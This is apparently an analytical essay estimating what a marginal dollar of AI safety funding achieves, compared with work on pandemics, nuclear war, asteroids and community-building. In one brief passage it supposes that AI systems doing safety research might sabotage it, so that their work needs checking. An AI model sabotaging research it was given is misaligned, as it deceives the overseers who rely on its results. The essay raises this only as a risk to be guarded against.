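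The assumption that success is complete and easy to recognise may fit AI safety worst. A technique that works on today's models can fail on stronger ones, so researchers might have a solution without knowing it, or believe they have one when they don't. Partial progress probably has some value too. Cotton-Barratt argued in companion articles that logarithmic returns are often a reasonable first approximation for a whole field, where researchers solve many separate problems one by one. That would keep the 1 ÷ X pattern without requiring one decisive breakthrough.

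### How much the world already spends

The most detailed current list of donors is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Its entries add up to about $570 million in 2025 and $1.85 billion expected in 2026. Coefficient Giving accounts for $409 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing in 2025 and is expected to give $250 million in 2026.

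Much of the apparent increase may not be research money. Many of the grants on the list also pay for policy work or recruitment, and some dollars are counted twice because one fund gives to another. Coefficient's $1 billion is for all catastrophic risks, and the OpenAI Foundation's programme also covers biological threats, cybersecurity and the effect of AI on young people. By November 2026 the foundation had not published a list of its grants.

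For earlier years, Longterm Wiki, citing an analysis on LessWrong, puts Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants from 2017 to 2024 at $336 million. Adding this to Manifund's figures, with an allowance for other early donors, gives a total of about $1 billion by the end of 2025 and $3 billion by the end of 2026. If the table is roughly right, one year of giving will have reduced the chance that the next $1 million succeeds from 145 in a million to 57 in a million.

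These totals leave out what AI companies and governments spend on safety themselves. They also leave out ordinary AI research that happens to make systems safer, some of which should count.

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025 and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The technical count includes 40 people at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind and 15 at OpenAI. It is much lower than the few thousand that effective altruism's introductory website gives for the alignment problem. It is also probably too low. The author estimated team sizes from websites, LinkedIn and published work, and agreed that the count misses many company employees who work on safety part of the time. One commenter noticed that revisions had consistently raised the estimates for past years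 and suspected that the true number was 50% to 100% higher.

Measuring effort in person-years instead of dollars nearly triples the estimated chance of success for the same date. If the technical field doubled every three years until it reached 600 people, it had put in roughly 3,000 person-years by the end of 2025. At the grantmaker's price of $100,000 per person-year, the range of difficulty from $10 million to $1 trillion becomes 100 to 10 million person-years, and $1 million buys ten more person-years, with about a 410 in a million chance of success. The estimates differ because donors had spent about $330,000 per person-year of technical research, not $100,000. A donor who can hire good researchers at the lower price gets a bargain, but most of the money has evidently bought less research per dollar.

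Future spending could be much larger. The technology site TNW reports a projection by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees have about $370 billion set aside for philanthropy, enough for $37 billion a year across all causes. If little of this reaches AI safety and total spending is $10 billion at the deadline, then with $3 billion already spent, the next $1 million has a 17 in a million chance of making the difference. If a tenth of the projected giving goes to AI safety for five years before the deadline, the total is over $20 billion and the chance falls to 8 in a million.

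Multiplying 17 in a million by the invented chances that a solution is needed (10%) and used (50%) gives a reduction in risk of about 0.9 in a million, close to the forum user's estimate. Both figures are guesses that happen to agree, and other reasonable inputs could make the result ten times larger or smaller.

### When is labour worth most?

In the deadline model, a dollar spent in the first year counts the same as one spent in the last. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) explains why this is unrealistic.

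Ord argues for delay because of what he calls nearsightedness. Somebody who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer may discover that they chose the wrong part of the problem, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools would have made it easy. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later. Sinick made a similar argument for waiting.

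Other kinds of work are worth more when they come early. Changing a movement's direction helps more before it has gone far the wrong way. Training and better organisation bring benefits in every later year. Recruitment can grow exponentially for a while, and Ord thought an early hour of it could very well produce a hundred hours of labour later. Some research also has to be done in sequence, which favours starting early, although he was least sure how much this mattered. He concluded that people worried about AI should spend the next decade mostly on strategy, skills and growth, and leave most research on specific risks until later. He made an exception for early research that would show whether the risk was credible or draw academics into the field.

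This advice assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. In the survey Ord used, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. One reader asked whether that was a long time, and argued that people who start early do a larger share of the work if AI arrives sooner than expected.

The deadline formula gives a reason to plan for short AI timelines even if they are no more likely than long ones. Suppose total spending by the deadline is equally likely to be $5 billion, because AI comes soon, or $50 billion, because it comes late. An extra dollar is ten times as likely to be decisive in the early case, so about 91% of its expected value comes from that case.

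In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, Ord gives a median date of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% chance that it takes between 3 and 100 years. The median is close to the one he used in 2014, but the time left has fallen from 26 years to 12. He gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within five years, so a book or new organisation that needs five years to have an effect keeps 80% of its expected value. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has a median of 2030 for AI as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. For someone who shares that median, the same project loses more than half its expected value. Ord guesses that when a person's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it remains the best about half the time once they account for AI timelines.

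He now also says that direct work on AI safety and governance is worth more if done early, because both fields will probably be less neglected later. In a podcast interview with Robert Wiblin in August 2026, he agreed that work aimed at short timelines is more concrete and prepares for the period when society will be least ready, but he rejected blanket advice to do only that work.

Short timelines also weaken the case for delaying research. Researchers can already experiment on systems that may closely resemble the dangerous ones, so waiting another few years would at most let them study systems that are even more similar. Short timelines weaken the case for recruitment even more, because a student who starts a doctorate today may finish after the critical period.

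### When AI does the research

AI systems that can do research affect both the deadline and the price of labour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

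*METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports a measured speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration and was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Readers cannot check all of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

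Doubling the speed of progress takes far more than a doubling of research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate:

1. A model's capabilities depend on its algorithms and on the computing power used to train it. The growth of computing power did not speed up, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before.
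2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of each, and labour must have become four to nine times as productive.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. To keep up the faster pace, labour probably has to be about ten times as productive by now.

Cotra calls the last figure very uncertain, but Anthropic staff informally report a similar speed-up of about 12 times. Anthropic also reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did in 2021 to 2024. From this, Kwa (2026), also at METR, infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree.

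The same arithmetic applies to safety research that relies on experiments. If its labour becomes ten times as productive and its computing power stays the same, its output rises by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. In Cotra's simple model, the values of one more researcher and one more chip both rise by the same factor, so the productivity gain doesn't by itself make computing power scarcer than people. People lose importance only if ideas are a poor substitute for experiments. In the extreme case, where every idea needs a fixed amount of computing to test, having ten times as many ideas adds nothing and a donor should buy only chips.

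AI labour also runs on chips, so if an AI agent can do most of a junior researcher's work, a grant for computing pays for that work as well as for experiments. The MATS fellowship's computing allowance on technical tracks is already up to 2.5 times the stipend. Mathematical work like the tiling programme needs few experiments, so cheap AI labour could speed it up by much more than 3.2 times.

The cost of that labour depends on the task. In December 2025 Ord estimated that the AI agents he examined, at their most efficient, did software work for between 40 cents and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Costs rose steeply near the limit of what a model could do. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, OpenAI's o3 cost about $350 an hour and failed half the time. METR has since proposed an "expenditure horizon", the point at which an agent becomes more expensive than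 a person. Newer models have changed the prices. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that Anthropic says its later Opus 5 model needs 26% fewer steps for similar performance.

Cheaper research adds surprisingly little to the value of a marginal donation, because everyone else's money also buys more research. In the earlier case, where the world has spent $3 billion and will spend another $7 billion before the deadline, the model gives a 21% chance of a solution in time, and the next million dollars has a 17 in a million chance of being decisive. If every future dollar bought ten times as much research, the chance of a solution would rise to 55%, but the next million dollars' chance of being decisive would rise only to 24 in a million.

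Even the larger benefit disappears if AI brings the deadline forward by as much as it speeds up safety work. METR's figures are for tasks with clear answers, which safety research often lacks, so AI may speed it up less than it speeds up the work that makes models more capable. Companies' priorities also matter, such as how they divide computing power between capabilities and safety. METR had planned to check this division at Anthropic, but Anthropic dropped that part of the assessment before METR reached a conclusion.

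The prospect of cheaper labour gives an individual donor a reason to wait after all. If a million dollars will buy ten times as much research next year, it is better to keep the money until then unless there is more than a 90% chance that the research will come too late. This applies only to work that AI will be able to do. Someone must first find ways to check an AI system's safety research for mistakes or sabotage, and a donor who waits for cheap AI labour to find them has to trust that labour before anyone has checked it.

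## How does AI safety compare with work on pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids?

Donors who doubt that anyone can say what AI safety research achieves can raise the same doubt about work on other dangers. A few people have published estimates for both, and by those estimates a dollar spent on AI safety reduces existential risk thousands of times more than a dollar spent on pandemics or asteroids. Much of that gap arises because they could extrapolate from records for the other dangers but had to guess for AI.

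### How likely is each catastrophe?

*How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, collects forecasts for three of the dangers. The table compares Ord's 2020 estimates of existential risk over the next century with forecasts from others, including the forecasting site Metaculus.

| Danger | Existential risk (Ord) | Other forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 11% chance of a thermonuclear war before 2070 (Metaculus, 2025) |
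| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 7.6% chance that one cuts the world's population by at least a tenth by 2100 (Metaculus, 2025) |
| AI | 10% | Over 10% before 2070 (Joseph Carlsmith, 2021); median of 5% (machine learning researchers, 2022) |

The two columns measure different things. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at about 5%, so his 0.1% implies that such a war would have a one-in-fifty chance of permanently destroying humanity's potential. A war that killed billions would not count as existential if the survivors' descendants eventually recovered, even after many millennia. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate by Luisa Rodriguez that a nuclear exchange between the United States and Russia would cause a famine killing 5.5 billion people on average. Shulman expects a smaller famine that would still kill billions.

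Ord's 10% estimate for AI risk combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance that it leads to existential catastrophe. His median date for transformative AI is now 2038, so if he kept the 20%, that estimate would nearly double.

The value of spending more on a danger depends on how much the money would reduce the risk, as well as on how likely the danger is. Jones (2025) calculates that if AI poses a 1% risk of death over the next two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to reduce it could be justified. He adds that this depends on how effective the spending is, a figure donors do not have.

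### A common price

The published estimates use different units, such as lives per dollar or dollars per year of life. They can all be converted into the price of removing 0.01 percentage points of existential risk:

price = cost × 0.0001 ÷ reduction in the probability of catastrophe

The forum user from earlier was comfortable paying $100 million, and the median limit collected in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* works out at about $460 million. Both figures are prices people would accept, while the estimates below are attempts to calculate what the work costs.

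### Early estimates for AI

Anna Salamon gave one of the first estimates in a 2009 talk at the Singularity Summit, where she encouraged people to write down rough calculations before choosing what to work on. According to The New Atlantis (2009), she assumed a 7% risk from AI and about 7 billion lives at stake. A reader commenting on a Singularity Institute fundraising appeal (2011) quoted her result as "something like 800 lives" per $100 of funding. At that rate, reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points, which is 700,000 expected deaths among 7 billion people, would cost about $88,000.

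If that price had held, $61 million would have removed the entire 7% risk. Donors have since spent roughly $3 billion on AI safety, and the forecasts above still range from 5% to over 10%. Salamon's figure could have been right for the first few dollars, when almost no one worked in the field. She told the audience not to trust the calculation too much, but also that the bargain seemed robust. She later withdrew the claim that it was robust and said her estimate had fallen but was still high.

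Two participants at a rationality camp produced an even lower price. *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* describes their model:

1. The risk from AI is 10%.
2. A hundred good papers would persuade the 30% of researchers who don't yet take safety seriously but could be convinced, and this would remove 30% of the risk.
3. Each paper costs about $100,000, the price of a graduate student for a year.

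*Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* estimates that $10 million removes three percentage points of risk, so removing 0.01 points costs about $33,000. It converts this to a little over two lives per dollar, but the correct figure is 21, because each dollar lowers the risk by three in a billion and there are 7 billion people. Even the lower figure made the author "instantly suspicious" of the model. One reply pointed out that the Singularity Institute did not endorse the paper, and that convincing 30% of researchers would not make the world anywhere near 30% safer.

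That objection concerns the model's weakest step. The cost of a student is easy to check, but the model includes nothing that links a researcher's change of mind to safer AI.

### Pandemics

*Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses three methods to estimate the chance that a biological catastrophe ends humanity.

- **A survey.** Participants at a 2008 conference on global catastrophes gave a median of 2% for extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100, and 0.05% for a natural one.
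- **Laboratory research.** An earlier assessment put the yearly chance that an American laboratory accident starts a global pandemic at between 0.002% and 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four to include other countries. They assumed that one such pandemic in 10,000 would be an existential catastrophe. Over a century, the risk is between 1 in 600,000 and 1 in 12,500.
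- **Past wars and attacks.** Deadlier attacks are rarer in a fairly regular way: one that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. They extended this pattern, and a similar one for wars, to events that kill more than 5 billion, and assumed that a tenth of the biological ones would end in extinction. The result is between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 7,000 per century.

The highest of these figures is about 12,000 times the lowest. Survey respondents estimated the chance of extinction directly, but the other two methods require a guess about how often a catastrophe causes extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie use 1 in 10,000 for a laboratory pandemic and 1 in 10 for an attack or biological war that kills 5 billion people. Those events differ greatly in size, but there are no past cases to check either number against.

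To estimate the cost, they considered bringing human and animal health systems everywhere up to minimum international standards, which the World Bank had estimated would prevent at least 20% of pandemics. They put the cost at about $250 billion over a century. They assumed that this would remove only 1% of the existential risk, because anybody trying to end humanity would probably design a disease to defeat medical defences.

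The price of 0.01 points is then $125 billion at best, using the survey's 2%, and about $1,600 trillion at worst. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's main conclusion was that preventing extinction is a better use of biosecurity money than preventing small attacks. They noted that the $250 billion does not affect this conclusion, because they used the same sum for both. But the sum matters a great deal when a donor compares biosecurity with AI.

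### Asteroids

Greaves and MacAskill (2021) give the most complete set of estimates in *The case for strong longtermism*, which compares work on asteroids, pandemics and AI with malaria nets. They start with asteroids as a relatively robust example.

NASA began a systematic search for near-Earth objects in 1996. By 2012 it had spent $71 million and found more than 90% of the nearby asteroids at least a kilometre wide, and all those at least ten kilometres wide across more than 99% of the sky. Greaves and MacAskill estimate that every $100 spent lowered extinction risk by at least 5 × 10^-16, which is a cost of at most $20 trillion per 0.01 percentage point of risk.

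The remaining work is much less cost-effective, because the search was so successful. The chance that an asteroid at least ten kilometres wide hits the Earth in the next century is about 1 in 150 million. Greaves and MacAskill assume that such an impact has a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that advance warning would cut this chance by a twentieth. They take the cost of finding the remaining objects to be at most $1.2 billion. Thornley's *Summary* of their paper gives the reduction in extinction risk as 1 in 300 billion. At that rate, reducing the risk by 0.01 percentage points would cost $36,000 trillion, or about 360 years of world output. This figure is useful only for comparison, since the remaining risk from large asteroids is far smaller than 0.01 percentage points.

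An earlier estimate by Jason Matheny, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie cite, was more favourable. He calculated that an asteroid deflection system would save a year of life for about $2.50. With his figure of 1.6 × 10^16 years of future life, which they also use, the price is $4 trillion.

### AI again

For AI, Greaves and MacAskill write that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" on which to base an estimate. Experts tended to put the risk of existential catastrophe from superintelligent AI at between 1% and 10%. Greaves and MacAskill used 0.1% to be cautious, and estimated that $1 billion of well-targeted spending would reduce that risk by at least 1% of its value. By these estimates, $1 billion lowers the risk by at least one in 100,000, so each reduction of 0.01 percentage points costs at most $10 billion.

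They give no calculation for the 1%. They were also judging a much smaller field, in which the only major foundation working on AI risk spent under $30 million a year. A billion dollars would have transformed that field. The same foundation, now called Coefficient Giving, expects to give about $1 billion to work on catastrophic risks in 2026 alone, so another billion would probably achieve less now.

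Few people have tried to do better. A first-year university student considering work on AI safety could not find a calculation of what one more researcher is worth, so they spent a month making one with the AI model Opus 4.6. The result, *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, puts the value at millions of dollars in donations to GiveWell, but it relies on the same kind of forecasts.

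The table puts the estimates side by side.

| Estimate | Inputs from records or costings | Inputs from judgement | Price of 0.01 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: *Safety Culture and the Marginal Effect of a Dollar* | Cost of a student | Risk, papers needed, effect of persuasion | $33,000 |
| AI: Salamon | None known | Risk, effect of funding | $88,000 |
| AI: Greaves and MacAskill | None | Risk, share removed by $1 billion | $10 billion |
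| Pandemics: Millett and Snyder-Beattie, survey | Cost of health systems | Risk, share removed | $125 billion to $5 trillion |
| Pandemics: same, past wars and attacks | Frequency of wars and attacks, cost | Chance of extinction, share removed | $18 trillion to $50 trillion |
| Pandemics: same, laboratory research | Assessment of laboratory accidents, cost | Chance of extinction, share removed | $31 trillion to $1,600 trillion |
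| Pandemics: Greaves and MacAskill | As in the two rows above | As in the two rows above | $55 trillion |
| Asteroids: same, search up to 2012 | Frequency of impacts, cost | Chance of extinction, share removed | $20 trillion |
| Asteroids: same, remaining search | Frequency of impacts, cost | Chance of extinction, share removed | $36,000 trillion |

None of these authors priced work against nuclear war, but the cautious 0.1% that Greaves and MacAskill use for AI equals Ord's figure for nuclear war. If $1 billion could prevent 1% of existential nuclear wars, the price of reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points would also be $10 billion. Their case for favoring AI safety over work on nuclear war would then need either a higher probability for AI or a reason to think that money achieves less against nuclear war.

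### Why the firmest numbers look worst

Astronomers can count asteroids, and the count limits how cost-effective further searching can be. Even if any large impact would certainly kill everyone and a completed search would certainly prevent it, Greaves and MacAskill's price for asteroid detection would fall by a factor of 2,000, to $18 trillion, which is still 1,800 times their price for AI. A donor can therefore reject every judgement in their asteroid estimate and still be confident that searching for the last few large asteroids is a poor way to reduce existential risk.

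There is no such limit for AI. Someone could estimate that $1 billion would prevent 10% of AI catastrophes instead of 1%, and no record would support or rule out the higher figure.

This alone would make the AI figure uncertain. It also tends to be high, for two reasons. First, the work that makes a danger measurable often makes it less urgent too. The search for big asteroids showed that none of those found was about to hit the Earth, and the price of further risk reduction rose from $20 trillion to $36,000 trillion. Second, humanity's long survival suggests that natural risks are small. Greaves and MacAskill cite an estimate, based on our species' 200,000 years so far, that natural dangers alone would leave us at least another 87,000 years on average. This implies a natural extinction risk of at most about 0.1% per century. Engineered diseases and advanced AI are too new for that record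 to be much evidence about them, so any really large risk is likely to be one of the new, poorly measured ones.

A donor should therefore expect estimates for the biggest opportunities to be uncertain, but should not treat that uncertainty as evidence that an opportunity is big. How much to discount uncertain estimates is a separate problem.

### Comparing like with like

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that reducing the risk from pandemics costs 5,500 times as much as reducing the risk from AI by the same amount. They estimated the two costs differently. For pandemics, they set aside the survey and used the lower estimates of the risk, which average about 1 in 22,000. Ord's estimate of 3% is 660 times as high. For AI, they had only expert opinion, though they used a figure one-tenth of the lowest in the experts' range.

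The 2008 conference survey gave median estimates of 5% for AI and 2% for engineered pandemics. With those estimates and everything else unchanged, the price is $200 million for AI and $125 billion for pandemics, and the ratio falls from 5,500 to 625. Only a factor of 2.5 comes from the survey. The other factor of 250 comes from assuming that removing 1% of the risk costs $250 billion for pandemics and $1 billion for AI.

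This comparison is unfair because the $250 billion pays for health systems across the world for a century, and would also prevent many ordinary deaths. Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that the programme was not designed to prevent extinction. Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest cheaper measures, including contingency plans for the worst outbreaks and tests to detect unknown diseases. They also note that the office supporting the Biological Weapons Convention had three staff and cost less than $1 million a year, while the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons had a budget of about $77 million. Nobody knows how much risk a larger office would remove, but even a small reduction would beat $125 billion per 0.01 points.

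Suppose instead that $1 billion of well-aimed work would remove 1% of any one of the three risks. With Ord's probabilities, reducing existential risk by 0.01 percentage points would then cost $100 million for AI, about $330 million for engineered pandemics and $10 billion for nuclear war. The next table changes only the assumptions about AI.

| Change to the AI assumptions | Price for AI | Order, cheapest first |
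|---|---|---|
| None (10% risk, 1% removed per $1 billion) | $100 million | AI, pandemics, nuclear war |
| Work is ten times as effective | $10 million | AI, pandemics, nuclear war |
| Risk is ten times lower | $1 billion | Pandemics, AI, nuclear war |
| Work is a tenth as effective | $1 billion | Pandemics, AI, nuclear war |
| Both of the last two | $10 billion | Pandemics, then AI and nuclear war equally |

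Asteroids stay last in every row, but a single tenfold error is enough to put pandemics ahead of AI, and reasonable people disagree by more than that about how much a billion dollars of safety research achieves. At the published price of $55 trillion for pandemics, however, AI would remain far ahead even if both of Greaves and MacAskill's AI inputs were ten times too high. A donor's choice between AI and pandemics therefore depends largely on whether some biosecurity projects are much better targeted at preventing extinction than the one behind that price. Such projects probably exist, so AI's lead is much less secure than the published figures suggest.

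### Surviving one danger to face another

These prices are calculated for each danger separately, so they still need the earlier adjustment for the chance that another danger destroys the future anyway. If AI carries a 20% risk and engineered pandemics carry 3%, pandemic prevention keeps 80% of its value and AI safety keeps 97%. This favours AI safety by a factor of about 1.2 (0.97 ÷ 0.8).

This correction is small compared with the other uncertainties, unless the donor is very pessimistic about AI. Someone who puts AI risk at 90% should count only a tenth of the value of pandemic prevention, so the correction favours AI safety by a factor of almost ten.

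For the same reason, the combined risk is less than the sum of the separate risks. Shulman and Thornley combine Ord's estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. The chance of escaping all three is 0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%, which leaves a 17% chance of at least one global catastrophe in the next century. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people.

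Timing can matter more than this. The estimates for pandemics and asteroids cover a hundred years, but advanced AI may arrive well before they end. If it arrives in 2038, it might destroy humanity or protect it much better against everything else. In either case, an asteroid search paid for today would mainly protect the next 12 years. If the risk of impact is constant, the search would provide about an eighth of the benefit originally estimated, so the same benefit would cost about eight times as much. Pandemic prevention loses less, because much of its $250 billion cost is for later upkeep that would no longer be needed.

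The dangers also differ in what they leave behind. *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* estimates only a 0.05% chance that life would never fully recover from a repeat of the mass extinction 66 million years ago, and says that an AI that wiped out humanity would very probably leave suitable successors. On that view, extinction is rarely an existential catastrophe, and all the cost estimates above are too low, although by different amounts. Greaves and MacAskill think the chance of humanity evolving again is minuscule. They also note that an AI takeover need not leave an empty universe, so how bad it would be depends on the AI's goals.

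### Where the categories overlap

These dangers share causes, so they are not independent, although it is convenient to assume they are. Shulman and Thornley warn that rival states may cut corners on safety in a race to build advanced AI. Those states also have nuclear weapons. Millett and Snyder-Beattie argue that war between great powers would increase the pressure to develop and use bioweapons. A project that made such a war less likely could reduce the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and bioweapons, and a donor who counted only one of these reductions would undervalue it.

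Advanced AI could itself reduce the other dangers. Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought that breakthroughs in diagnosis, vaccines and treatment might cut the risk of extinction from disease by many orders of magnitude, and capable AI would presumably bring such breakthroughs sooner. This can be a reason to prefer safety research to delaying AI. On Ord's figures, pandemics and nuclear war together add about 0.03 percentage points of existential risk a year. If safe AI would remove that risk, postponing it by ten years adds about 0.3 points. A delay is then worthwhile only if it lowers the risk from AI by more than 0.3 points, which is an easy condition to meet for anyone who puts that risk at 10% or 20%.

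The same advances might first increase these risks. The Aum Shinrikyo cult in Japan sought biological weapons to cause human extinction, and failed partly because it lacked the expertise. In 2017 Millett and Snyder-Beattie thought that no terrorist group yet had the skill to cause a biological catastrophe, but they saw the spread of that skill as the main source of future risk, though their models left it out. An AI system that could guide an amateur through the difficult steps would spread that skill quickly. AI might also raise the risk of nuclear war. Shulman and Thornley mention that new technology could make a country doubt its ability to strike back after an attack, giving it a reason to strike first. AI that could locate hidden submarines might have this effect.

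It is then unclear which cause a project belongs to. Training a model to refuse to help with bioweapons is AI safety research, but it works by preventing a pandemic. Suppose that a third of Ord's 3% risk from engineered pandemics comes from people who would need an AI's help. That one percentage point could count as AI risk or as pandemic risk, and a donor who adds up forecasts for the two may count it twice. A biosecurity group that screens orders for synthetic DNA would be reducing the same risk. The donor can compare the two projects by how many would-be attackers each would stop and at what cost, without first deciding whether AI or pandemics is the more important cause.

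## What do spreading rationality and building a community achieve?

Unlike safety research or disease surveillance, broad interventions such as teaching people to reason well or recruiting people who want to do good might help with AI, pandemics and risks nobody has thought of yet. In 2013, Sinick preferred such activities to Friendly AI research. But their effect is indirect, since a workshop or student group reduces risk only if someone who attended later does something useful.

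### Why people might be the best purchase

Funding for AI safety is growing quickly, perhaps faster than good judgement about how to use it. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) expects billions of dollars in new donations as the value of AI companies rises. He thinks progress will be limited less by funding than by knowledge of how to use money and people well.

Recruiting a single researcher also looks like good value. At earlier prices, a MATS fellowship costs $40,800 and a year of research costs about $100,000. If the fellowship causes someone to do ten extra years of research, it produces $1 million of work, or about 24 times its cost.

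This calculation leaves out the researcher's salary, which somebody has to pay for ten years. The case for recruitment therefore depends heavily on capable people being scarcer than money. If money is the main limit, the recruit's salary could have paid another researcher, and the field gains little. If capable people are the main limit, the money would otherwise have gone unspent or been spent on something worse.

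Better reasoning might matter most where nobody has a settled plan. Arden Koehler runs the web programme at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. In *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, Koehler (2025) argues that people still don't know which work on AI helps, so they must keep revising their plans. For example, researchers only recently began to worry about small groups using AI to seize power. A donor who had funded only work on the dangers known ten years ago would have missed this one, while a person trained to look for new dangers could have switched to working on it.

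Efforts to spread rationality and build a community have had some impressive successes. Around 1,900 people have attended CFAR programmes of four and a half days or longer, according to *What's going on at CFAR?*, and some went on to work at MIRI or to help found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and other large risks. Marius Hobbhahn credits MATS with the existence of Apollo Research, his AI safety organisation. But a donor needs to know how often such successes happen, how long they take, and what would have happened without the programmes.

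### When a multiplier pays

Suppose that a dollar of field-building (spending that recruits, trains or connects people) eventually produces m dollars' worth of direct work. If that work arrives after t years, and work loses a share d of its usefulness with each year of delay, the dollar is worth

m × (1 − d)^t

compared with a dollar spent on direct work today. With m = 5 and d = 30%, it is worth 1.7 after three years and 0.6 after six. The same programme can therefore be much better or much worse than direct research, depending on how soon its recruits start work.

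The table gives the delay at which field-building and direct work are equally good.

| Multiplier (m) | d = 20% | d = 30% | d = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.1 years | 1.9 years | 1.0 year |
| 5 | 7.2 years | 4.5 years | 2.3 years |
| 25 | 14.4 years | 9.0 years | 4.6 years |
| 100 | 20.6 years | 12.9 years | 6.6 years |

AI timelines affect d, because work that arrives after the critical period is useless. Ord's one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years implies a loss of about 4% a year from this cause. Someone who puts the chance at 50% within four years should use about 16%. With m = 5 and a six-year delay, field-building is worth 3.8 on Ord's timelines and 1.8 on the shorter ones, so it comes out ahead in both cases. A d of 30% would require a further reason, such as the field becoming crowded or AI taking over the recruits' work. Short timelines alone justify dismissing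 recruitment only if the multiplier is low or the deadline is very near.

However, the formula overstates the value of long careers because it treats all the work as arriving at once. If the $5 of work arrives as 50 cents a year for ten years, beginning three years from now, it is worth 0.56 instead of 1.7 at d = 30%. At that rate, most of the work in a "decades-long" career comes too late to count for much.

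### What rationality training changes

CFAR randomised admission to an early workshop in 2012, accepting 15 applicants and keeping 17 as controls. A year later it found no visible improvement in income, happiness or exercise, although emotional stability and confidence in handling problems had risen. The trial could have missed real effects because it had only 32 people, and it could have produced some false ones because it asked so many questions.

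CFAR's larger study, Keys's *2015 Longitudinal Study*, had no control group. It surveyed 196 people about a week before a four-day workshop and asked them the same kinds of questions roughly a year later, when 135 replied. Thirteen of the 24 measures improved by a statistically significant amount. The table shows the changes in a selection of the measures, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Change | Significant? |
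|---|---|---|
| Using effective approaches to projects | 0.45 | Yes |
| Finding emotions helpful to one's goals | 0.41 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with work or study | 0.36 | Yes |
| Rate of finding useful new techniques | 0.34 | Yes |
| Conscientiousness | 0.24 | Yes |
| Happiness | 0.19 | Yes |
| Logic puzzle | 0.19 | No |
| Income | 0.05 | No |
| Useful conversations about one's own flaws and plans | 0.02 | No |
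| Hours worked | −0.10 | No |

A change of 0.45 would move an average participant from the 50th percentile of the original group to about the 67th. But participants rated themselves, and the workshop may have taught them which answers sound good. Keys puts less trust in the answers about emotions and about planning for obstacles, which was part of the measure of effective approaches. Emotions and effective approaches show the two largest effects in the table.

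Participants might also have improved without the workshop. Keys points out that happiness and emotional stability do not usually rise during people's twenties, and that people surveyed after 15 months had not improved more than those surveyed after six. He also estimates that the missing replies inflated the results only slightly. People may sign up when their lives feel stuck and then recover naturally, which is harder to rule out. CFAR's staff told Keys they thought participants tended to arrive when their lives were going slightly better than usual, but this is weak evidence.

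The study gives a donor very little evidence about reasoning. In the logic puzzle, Jack looks at Anne and Anne looks at George. Jack is married, George is not, and nobody knows about Anne. Participants were asked whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one. The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married, and 34% got it right before the workshop, compared with 43% of a separate group afterwards. That difference could easily be due to chance. Keys also tested three biases, but the participants as a whole showed no significant sign of any of them, so the study could hardly detect an improvement.

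Psychologists have much stronger evidence that training can improve particular judgements, because their experiments, unlike CFAR's survey, had control groups. In a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency in the early 2010s, about an hour of training in probabilistic reasoning made forecasts roughly a tenth more accurate. In other experiments, educational games and videos reduced several common biases, and some of the benefit remained two months later.

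However, these studies measured answers to test questions or forecasts of events whose outcomes would soon be known. People who choose a career or a research grant to protect the far future get no such quick feedback. None of the studies measured whether trained people made those choices better, and Keys notes that CFAR's study did not focus on participants' effect on the world.

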